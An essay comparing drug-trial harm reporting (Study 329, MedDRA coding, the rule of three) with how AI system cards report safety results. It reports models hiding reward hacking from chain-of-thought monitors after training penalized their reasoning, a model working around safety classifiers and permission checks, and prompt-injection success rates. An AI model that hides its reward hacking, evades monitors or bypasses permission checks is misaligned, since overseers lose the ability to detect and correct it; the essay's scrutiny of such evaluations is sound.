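Outsiders usually can't trace a result through an AI company's files in this way, but they can see when the company publishes a system card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its newest model, without one. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. A Google spokesperson said that the model had gone through "pre-release testing". If so, Google had results that the public could not yet see, though nothing indicates that they were bad. Google later published a card, which is one of the three that Reed and colleagues graded.

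xAI (2025) dated its card for Grok 4 August 20, about six weeks after it launched the model in July. The card covers the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and capabilities that could help an attacker. Customers who started using Grok 4 at launch had to do so without that information.

Chinese developers often seem to publish safety results late. SemiAnalysis counted 31 models with a matching safety result, and for 22 of them the result came out only after launch.

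A six-week delay is long for a flagship AI model, though it would be trivial for a drug that stays on sale for decades. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. If GPT-5.6's card had come six weeks late, it would have been unavailable for most of the time that GPT-5.6 was the company's newest major model.

OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, and the Astra card's change log shows that the company added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix 19 days after launch. A developer that improves a test shouldn't have to wait until its next model to publish the results. But anyone studying whether a card came out on time needs to check the date of each result as well as the card's date.

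### OpenAI's missing loss-of-control tiers

Even a card published on launch day can lack an assessment that readers expected. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of this. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the allegation and the company's reply.

California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published its framework in May. It covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra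 without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counts these releases as at least three violations. It made a similar accusation in February about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said that an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, is the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI assessed Astra under the older policy and gave it the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that this policy doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

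OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports part of the complaint. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. A reader could fairly expect the Astra card to include something about the loss-of-control assessment.

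However, OpenAI doesn't say that it will publish the tier itself. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so at least one of the ratings that critics found missing could not have existed in the form they describe.

The Astra card contains relevant evidence, including the alignment tests and the simulation on internal coding tasks, but not OpenAI's overall judgment of what that evidence means for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across various kinds of tests, including checks on its written reasoning. The card reports how often OpenAI's monitors flagged the model, but it doesn't assign a tier that would show whether OpenAI thinks the model could get past them.

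It is also unclear whether OpenAI assigned a tier and kept it private or never assigned one. The company doesn't say in the statements that Forlini quotes. Medical researchers could settle a similar question with Merck's memos, but outsiders would need OpenAI's internal risk assessment to settle this one.

Publishing such an assessment is at least feasible. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter of about 30 pages or more on loss of control. It covers how control might fail, which capability thresholds the model has reached, and how serious the overall risk is.

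### Harms that nobody looked for

Heart attacks and deaths are hard to miss, but the way staff ask about milder harms can distort a comparison between two drugs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people on the blood pressure pill and 50 of 1,000 on the placebo have dizzy spells. If the nurse asks only whether anything has been wrong, many patients will leave out the dizziness because they think it's trivial or blame their age. If one in five mentions it, the trial will record 20 cases on the pill and 10 on the placebo. If the nurse reads out a list of symptoms that includes dizziness, the trial might record every case.

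As with the missing faints, the ratio between the groups stays the same, but the number of extra cases per 1,000 people is 10 with the general question and 50 with the list. If a rival company tests an identical pill using the list, its pill will seem to cause five times as many dizzy spells because the company asked more thoroughly. A doctor who compared the two reports without knowing how each trial asked would prefer the pill whose maker had been less careful.

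How long researchers follow patients also affects which harms they find. Psaty and Kronmal point out that the Alzheimer's trials differed from many other Merck trials because they planned to analyze safety by intention to treat, so staff kept following most patients after they stopped treatment. In the longer trial, seventeen of the deaths among patients assigned to rofecoxib happened after they had stopped taking it. If staff had stopped following patients when treatment ended, no later analysis could have included those deaths.

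An AI developer can miss a behavior because no test for it exists yet. One example involves the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehavior, which works less well if the model can control what it writes there. A benchmark called CoTControl measures that ability. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any current model, and that nobody knew at release because the benchmark didn't exist. A disclosure rule could only have required Google to test the model later and update the card.

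Training can also make a known behavior harder to find. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a program might write code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

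Cheng quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought the problem was going away.

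Those percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's answers, so the counts also depend on how many shortcuts the model took. Suppose it took 1,000 at the start and mentioned 888 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 1,260 at the end and mention about 801, a fall of about 10%. The number it didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459. These counts are rough, because Google inferred the 26% from features of the solutions and didn't count the shortcuts directly.

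Relying on a model's written reasoning is a little like waiting for patients to complain. Google could see the shortcuts the model didn't mention because it also examined the solutions, much as a nurse might take a patient's blood pressure instead of asking how they feel. The comparison is imperfect because a trial nurse doesn't normally give patients a reason to stop complaining, and the penalty did something close to that. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Both were research runs of limited scope, though, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

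Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. The essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can give a misleading picture of current models. Researchers might not notice that a model is gaming its tests, or might mistake bad behavior for an honest error because the reasoning looks innocent. The essay also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't currently rely much on monitoring written reasoning, which limits the damage to the company's published claims. A developer that does rely on it should tell readers whether any training rewarded or penalized the reasoning. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model that admits to few shortcuts is behaving better or only admitting less.

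## How grouping and scoring choices hide a harm

A report can count every recorded harm and still mislead by how it groups them. In a drug trial, the company's coders decide the grouping when they translate the staff's notes into standard terms. In an AI safety test, the developer decides it by sorting prompts into categories, setting the rules for a pass and choosing a grader.

### From a nurse's words to a coded term

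In the blood pressure example, "fainted" became "syncope". If another nurse wrote "passed out at work", a coder would give it the same term so that a computer can count the two events together. In MedDRA, these standard terms are called preferred terms, and each one sits under a broad heading called a system organ class, usually for a part of the body. The company can count events by preferred term, by heading or by both.

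The dictionary used to code side effects can change which body system a harm is counted under. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) compares MedDRA with ADECS, a dictionary that the drug company SmithKline Beecham used in the 1990s. It reports that "sore throat" stays "sore throat" in MedDRA, while the company's coders changed it to "pharyngitis", an inflammation that counts as a respiratory disorder. But in people taking certain antidepressants, a sore throat can come from a muscle spasm, which belongs under the nervous system. Coders using MedDRA also have some choice, and can file dizziness, for example, under either the heart and circulation or the nervous system.

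Splitting one problem among several terms can remove it from a report. Suppose coders record "agitation" in 3% of patients on a drug, "anxiety" in 2% and "nervousness" in 2%. A report that lists only events affecting at least 5% of patients would omit all three, although together they would affect 7% if no patient was recorded under more than one term. If all the anxious and nervous patients were also recorded as agitated, the combined figure would be 3%.

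Thresholds like this are common, and the trial registry allows thresholds of up to 5% for non-serious events. Le Noury and colleagues warn that a problem affecting more than 10% of patients could vanish if coders spread it across enough terms, an effect they call "dilution".

Merging side effects into one total can also hide the same problem. If the report gave only a total for the nervous system, it would count agitation together with headaches, which are common even among people on a placebo.

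### What "emotional lability" meant in Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. Each took paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, paid for the trial.

Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". Their table of side effects, which had a 5% threshold, listed "emotional lability" in six patients on paroxetine, three on imipramine and one on placebo. The term normally means rapidly changing moods.

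Someone who read only the table might have thought "emotional lability" meant that the teenagers cried easily. The text reported that five patients on paroxetine had serious "emotional lability (e.g., suicidal ideation/gestures)". The article therefore did disclose suicidal thoughts and behavior, but in a parenthesis and under a label that few readers would have connected with suicide.

GSK had used the label "emotional lability" before. Its *Appendix VII*, a set of case histories, includes a patient who took paroxetine in a 1993 trial for a condition other than depression. The staff wrote "suicidal gesture", but the event was coded under the preferred term "emotional lability".

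The broad label did help these cases get into the article's table. With 93 patients on paroxetine, a term had to apply to at least five of them to reach 5%. If coders had split the six cases equally among suicidal thoughts, self-harm and overdose, each term would have had two patients and none would have appeared in the table.

For the reanalysis, Le Noury and colleagues recoded the staff's original words from the clinical study report with MedDRA, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. The table gives the number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior according to each source.

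| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis more than doubled the gap between paroxetine and placebo, from 4.2 to 9.5 patients per 100. The relative risk rose much less, from 4.7 to 5.1, because the placebo count also went up.

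Recoding explains only part of the increase. Le Noury and colleagues also counted events from the taper, the one to two and a half weeks in which patients came off the drug. The company had assigned many of these events to the trial's later phase. For example, it classed a patient who attempted suicide three days after stopping paroxetine as a dropout from the later phase.

Some classifications are also open to dispute. Le Noury and colleagues call one imipramine case and one placebo case only "possible", and they name three others that another team might code differently.

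Some adverse events never reached the coders. Le Noury and colleagues checked the original forms for 93 patients, about a third of the total, who had all dropped out or become suicidal. For the 31 on paroxetine, the forms recorded 159 adverse events of all kinds, but the company's listing had only 136. These patients were not a random sample, so the shortfall may have been different for the rest.

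### Psychiatric events in the same group as headaches

Keller and colleagues also merged different kinds of harm. Their "nervous system" heading covered emotional lability, hostility, insomnia, nervousness, sleepiness and tremor, along with headache and dizziness. It included 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or 1.7 times as many on paroxetine after adjusting for group size.

Headache and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, about four times as many. Some of these, such as tremor and sleepiness, are not psychiatric. But when Le Noury and colleagues counted psychiatric events separately and dropped the 5% threshold, they found a similar imbalance, with 103 on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

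Counting events without regard to severity can also make two groups look more alike than they are. Investigators in Study 329 rated 32 psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, compared with six on placebo. A table that counts a mild headache and a suicide attempt as one event each can't show that difference.

### The original authors' reply

Nine of the original authors objected to the reanalysis in a letter, which Healy (2015) reprints in *Study 329* with his own response. They wrote that MedDRA was not available when they did the study, and that they had used an approach based on the FDA's dictionary of the time. They agreed that MedDRA was better, but did not accept that improved results from a newer tool were a valid criticism of their work. They called it "pejorative and wrong" to describe their trial as "misreported".

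The nine authors also complained of a double standard, because the reanalysis held the drug's benefits to rigorous statistical standards but included no statistical tests of its harms. Healy, who worked on the reanalysis, replied that no trial is designed to detect harms adequately, so a harm may be real even if it is not statistically significant.

Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how the cases are coded. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the drug had no effect. That probability is about 0.21 for the article's five cases on paroxetine and one on placebo, and about 0.02 for the reanalysis's eleven and two, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. If all three disputed cases were on paroxetine and another team removed them, it would rise to about 0.10. The recoded figures are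 good reason for concern about the drug, but one small trial isn't enough to establish how large the risk is.

In a later reply, the original authors accused the reanalysis team of bias and of rating harms without blinding. In *Study 329*, Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016) answered that both coders were blind to treatment. They added that the term "emotional lability" came from the company's coders, while the staff who interviewed the patients had written about suicidal thoughts and behavior.

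The dictionary's age may explain the label, though Healy asks whether ADECS really offered no alternative. It doesn't explain where the article put headaches, because the company's clinical study report used the same dictionary and put them under "body as a whole". Somebody moved them for the article, and the available records don't show why.

Two members of the reanalysis team had competing interests. Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini for his expert opinion on Study 329. The team posted its coding online so that others could challenge it.

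### How trials can limit the problem

Investigators can reduce these disputes by choosing their dictionary and groupings before they see any results. The protocol for Study 329 said the company would compare coded events but did not name a dictionary.

They can also have outsiders do the sorting. *Clinical features of patients with treatment emergent suicidal behavior following Paroxetine* (Kraus, 2015) describes how GSK later did this for possible suicidal events. The company wrote a narrative of each case, leaving out the treatment and other details that might bias a reader. Three experts engaged through Columbia University then read each narrative and chose from a fixed list of codes, which separated suicide attempts from suicidal thoughts and from self-injury with unknown intent.

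A better chart helps less if its categories are poor. Phillips, Cro and colleagues (2022), in *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials*, recommend a dot plot that shows how often each type of event occurred in each trial group and gives the counts. But a row in this plot can be a single symptom or a whole body system. A single row for "nervous system" events in Study 329 would have hidden the same psychiatric harms that the article's total hid. For data with severity ratings, Phillips and colleagues recommend a bar chart that divides each type of event into mild, moderate and severe.

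*Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites incomplete safety data as one reason why trials of antidepressants in adolescents remain hard to interpret.

### How an average hides a weak category

An overall safety score can hide a harm in the same way as the "nervous system" total. Suppose a developer tests two models on 20 categories of harmful request, with 100 prompts in each. The old model fails twice in every category, for a total of 40 failures. The new model fails only 20 times, but every failure is on self-harm.

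| Result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on self-harm | 2 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Failures in the other 19 categories | 38 of 1,900 | 0 of 1,900 |
| Score on self-harm | 98% | 80% |
| Overall score | 98% | 99% |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had halved the failure rate, even though the new model fails ten times as often when somebody asks about self-harm. The overall score is still useful, because the model did improve in 19 categories, but a parent or a school can't use it to judge whether the model is safe for a teenager in distress.

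Publishing all 20 scores would solve that problem but create a smaller one, because readers who pick out the worst score will often see a weakness that isn't there. If a model's true failure rate is 2% in every category, there is about a 65% chance that at least one category will have five or more failures in 100 by luck. Twenty failures in 100 are far too many to blame on luck, but for smaller differences readers need margins of error or a repeat test.

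Real scores also vary by category. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm but only 80.6% of those about violence and extremism.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by the share of real user queries in that category. With their inputs, this gives about one self-harm failure and about 900 sexual content failures per 100,000 queries. (Their table prints about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.) These figures are rough, because test prompts may be harder or easier than what real users write.

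But weighting by use makes rare categories count for less. One bad answer to a suicidal user could matter more than hundreds of sexual jokes, so a developer that weights by use also needs to consider severity. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates.

Some recent system cards do include a breakdown. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives self-harm conversations their own row, so the new model's weakness in the example would show up there. But within a row, every failed conversation counts the same, whether the model made one clumsy remark or gave dangerous advice.

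The overview of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a similar limit. The total number of flags fell by about half, but a reader can't tell from the overview whether one kind of serious misbehavior became more common.

Even a narrow category can mix different abilities. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether these questions test recall of facts or reasoning and planning. A higher score could mean the model had memorized more facts or had become better at planning an attack, which would be more worrying.

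### How the format of a test hides a difference

The scoring rule can also hide a difference between models. On the virology test, OpenAI's o3 and o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when they had to find every correct answer.

An all-or-nothing scoring rule can magnify a small difference between models. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model must judge all of them correctly to get the point. A model that is right about each statement 81% of the time, independently of the others, will get 0.81⁵, or about 35%, of the questions right. A model that is right 85% of the time will get about 44%. The four-point gap on single statements becomes a nine-point gap on whole questions. The real test may not have five statements per question, but the same effect applies to any test that requires several correct judgments for one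 point.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning it could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. That is plausible, though 59% seems low for a ceiling. Chance is another possible explanation, and OpenAI's card gave no margin of error for this test that would help judge it. OpenAI also used an early version with slightly different questions, so the drop from 59% to 44% isn't an exact measure of how much harder the new format is.

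Differences in test format can also distort comparisons between models and people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the results easier to interpret. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had, so some of Gemini's apparent advantage on that test may come from the format.

Developers can avoid most of this confusion by saying what they changed. In the same o3 card, OpenAI explained that it had turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, into open-ended ones. Reed and colleagues praise how clear this explanation was.

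### Changes to the grader or the categories

Many safety tests use another AI model as the grader, and developers replace graders as better or cheaper ones appear. A new grader may be stricter or more lenient, which would shift the scores even if the tested model hasn't changed.

Suppose an old model gives 100 bad answers out of 1,000, and the grader catches 90% of them. The next model gives 120 bad answers out of 1,000, but the developer switches to a grader that catches only 60%. Neither grader flags good answers as bad.

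| Model and grader | Bad answers | Failures found | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old grader | 100 | 90 | 91.0% |
| New model, new grader | 120 | 72 | 92.8% |
| Old model, new grader | 100 | 60 | 94.0% |

A card that compared the first two rows would show an improvement, although the model had become worse. The developer can produce the last row, which reveals the mistake, by running the old model's stored answers through the new grader. This takes little work compared with a new test. Under the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied, developers should name the model behind an automated grader, describe any changes to it and say whether they checked it against human graders or other automated ones. If the card includes those details, a reader can at least tell when two scores come from different graders.

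Redefining a category can have the same effect. Suppose a self-harm category has 60 prompts about self-injury and 40 about eating disorders, and a model fails 12 of the self-injury prompts and none of the others. Its failure rate is 12%. If the developer then gives eating disorders their own category, the self-harm failure rate rises to 20%, though the model is the same. A developer that instead merged the two categories could cut its published self-harm rate from 20% to 12% without fixing anything. Moving the headaches in Study 329 from one heading to another worked in much the same way.

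A score also depends on whether the developer grades whole conversations or single replies. Mythos 5.1 scored 60% on self-harm without a system prompt, under Anthropic's rule that one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If each conversation had ten replies and each failed conversation had only one bad reply, scoring the replies separately would give 96%. Anthropic's rule is stricter, and it makes sense for a vulnerable user who reads the whole conversation. But if another company scored replies separately and reported 96%, the two models could be equally safe.

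Developers need not keep a bad test for the sake of consistency. When they change one, they can publish results from both versions for at least one model, much as Le Noury and colleagues printed the old and new coding side by side. OpenAI did something close to this when it added Astra's results on the updated alignment tests to its card. If only the grader has changed, the developer can rescore the old transcripts, but if the prompts have changed, it has to run the old model again, which requires having kept the snapshot.

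## Denominators and rare harms

A failure rate depends on the denominator the developer uses. The same failures can look rare per reply and common per user. Similarly, a drug's side effects can look equally frequent in two groups if the comparison ignores how long each group took part. The denominator matters most when a test finds no failures, because it determines how much reassurance the result gives.

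### Patients, replies and users

Suppose a year-long trial gives 1,000 people a new pill and another 1,000 a placebo, and ten people in each group have a bad fall. The risk per patient is 1% in both groups. But if half the people on the pill quit after three months and staff stop following them, the pill group has 625 patient-years of follow-up (500 + 500 × 0.25), while the placebo group has 1,000. The rate is then 16 falls per 1,000 patient-years on the pill and 10 on the placebo.

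Rates per patient-year can also mislead when the risk changes over time. If a drug causes allergic reactions only in the first week, a two-year trial will show about half as many reactions per patient-year as a one-year trial, though the drug is no safer. Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, warn that researchers may underestimate a drug's effect when patients drop out or don't take it. One solution they mention is time-to-event analysis, which accounts for when each harm happened and how long each patient was followed. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, ask authors to define who is in each analysis and to report the number of participants in each group for each main result.

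AI developers have more units to choose from. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot, which replies ten times in each. Of the 100,000 replies, 50 are harmful, and they occur in 20 conversations with five people. The failure rate is 0.05% of replies, 0.2% of conversations or 0.5% of users. A parent would probably care most about the rate per user, while an engineer comparing two models might prefer the rate per reply, because it depends less on how long people chat.

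The gap can be wider for agents, because one task may take hundreds of steps. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or permission checks during internal use, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". If a completion is one output and a task takes 200 of them, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that this happens in almost 2% of tasks.

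Testers who attack a model can also count the hours they spend. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working cyberattacks. Hours are better for estimating how much effort an attacker would need, and requests are better for estimating how often the model complies.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for two denominators at once.

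| Possible sign of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

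Small percentages of a very large number of users are still a lot of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimates that, of roughly 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 (0.07%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

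These are counts of people who may be in distress, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. They are most useful as a denominator, an estimate of how many people each week could be badly hurt by a bad answer. To get a harm rate, readers would also need to know how often ChatGPT gives bad answers. OpenAI says that an update cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could still leave 1% of the 1.2 million people getting a bad answer, which would be 12,000 people a week, or 0.1%, which would be 1,200.

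The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test for it is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, then among a million people it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flag about 10,000 who are healthy. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

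### What zero failures can rule out

When a test finds no failures, readers can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent of one another. It passes a single run with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is therefore the one for which

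(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate, meaning the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, is 0.3%. If people then have 100 million similar conversations with the model, as many as 300,000 could go wrong, though the true number could also be zero. Rates somewhat below the bound are easy to miss. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure. A developer would need three million runs without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

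Drug trials reach this limit sooner, because recruiting patients is much harder than running prompts. If a pill seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people taking it has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Researchers would need about 30,000 people on the pill for a 95% chance of seeing one, and a single case would prove little if the same illness also occurs in people who don't take it. If five million people later took the pill, it would harm about 500 of them. Doctors' reports can reveal such a harm once the drug is on sale, but they usually come without a denominator.

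AI developers can test their products far more cheaply than drug makers can, but those products also get far more use than drugs do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) states that test sets typically have hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

### Running the same prompt many times

The rule of three works only if the runs are independent, and runs of the same prompt usually aren't. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts, runs each one 50 times and sees no failures in the 1,000 runs. If the model's behavior depends mostly on the prompt, the fiftieth run of a prompt adds little to the first 49, and the developer still knows little about how the model responds to prompts other than those 20.

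Statisticians adjust for the correlation between runs of the same prompt with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is that correlation. ρ is 0 if runs of one prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

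With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (49 × 0.5) = 25.5. The 1,000 runs then provide about as much information as 39 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 7.7%.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% |

(The rule of three is slightly too high for small numbers. The exact bounds in the last two rows are about 7.4% and 14%.)

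The developer can't tell from this test which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires checking whether failures cluster in a few prompts, and the test produced no failures. The developer could assume a value from a similar test or, better, run 1,000 different prompts once each.

One of Anthropic's tests produced enough failures for a rough estimate of the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in ten scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, about 26 scenarios should have had at least one success. Under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model for clustered data, these counts imply a correlation of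 about 0.4. This is one kind of attack on one product, so the figure may not carry over to other tests, but it suggests that 0.5 isn't an absurd assumption.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attack attempts across 110 scenarios succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.3% if all the attempts were independent and 2.7% if each scenario counts only once. If attempts in the same scenario had a correlation of 0.4, the bound is about 1.3%.

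### How system cards state denominators

Anthropic made that calculation possible by reporting results for both attempts and scenarios, which can differ widely. When an automated attacker tried to hijack Fable 5.1 while the model was operating a computer, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but those successes came in two of only 14 scenarios. In one set of coding tests, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. The share of scenarios matters more to an attacker who can try 200 times, as this one could.

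The 9.26% also covers answers from two models. Safety classifiers had routed 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. All the attempts are the right denominator for a customer, who gets whichever model answers. For the robustness of Fable 5.1, the right denominator is the 369, which at best give an upper bound of about 0.8% on the attack success rate. The result may not apply to the other requests, because the classifiers determined which ones reached Fable 5.1.

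When a table gives no counts, like the one on self-harm, a reader can sometimes estimate them from the margin of error. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time without a system prompt, plus or minus 6 points. If that is a 95% margin and the conversations were independent, there were about 140 of them. With the prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, the model scored 100%, and the table gives no margin, presumably because the usual formula gives zero when there are no failures. If that test also had about 140 conversations, the true failure rate could be up to about 2% by the rule of three.

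OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for some of the tests in the Astra card that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In another jailbreak test, the attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. In its discussion of limitations, which it expanded after launch, OpenAI notes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

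Yu and colleagues found that public benchmarks typically report a single number with no confidence interval. They suggest calling this number an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, since it describes only the prompts tested.

### Failure rates in tests and in use

Developers often choose prompts that are likely to make a model fail. They did so for the main test set in the Astra card and for the 2025 mental health tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. In a related set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would be wrong, because most of those users' conversations are probably easier than the test conversations.

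Hard prompts are useful because they produce enough failures to compare models. If a model fails in four of every 100,000 ordinary replies, a random sample of 1,000 replies will contain no failures about 96% of the time. Two models could both show no failures in such a sample even if one were ten times as safe as the other.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers (2026) used an automated grader to estimate how often ChatGPT models misbehaved in real conversations. They compared those estimates with results from OpenAI's tests on hard prompts. The table gives some of their figures for GPT-5.4.

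| Category | Failures on hard test prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The test results are a poor guide even to which failures are most common. In testing, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on violence prompts as on sexual content prompts, but in actual use it produced disallowed sexual content about eight times as often as disallowed violence. This may be because users ask for sexual content more often, or because the test prompts in one category were harder.

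The 0.0% for extremism also doesn't mean that the model became worse after release, because even 1,000 runs without a failure would be consistent with a rate of up to 300 failures per 100,000. The columns have different denominators, since every test prompt in this category concerns extremism and very few ChatGPT replies do. If one reply in 1,000 did, 4.6 failures per 100,000 replies would mean that the model failed in 4.6% of the replies about extremism.

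Changes in the failure rate on hard prompts from one model to the next can also be misleading. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. Across three model launches, Williams and colleagues found that hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only seven of the 13 cases where a category's rate in use changed by at least half.

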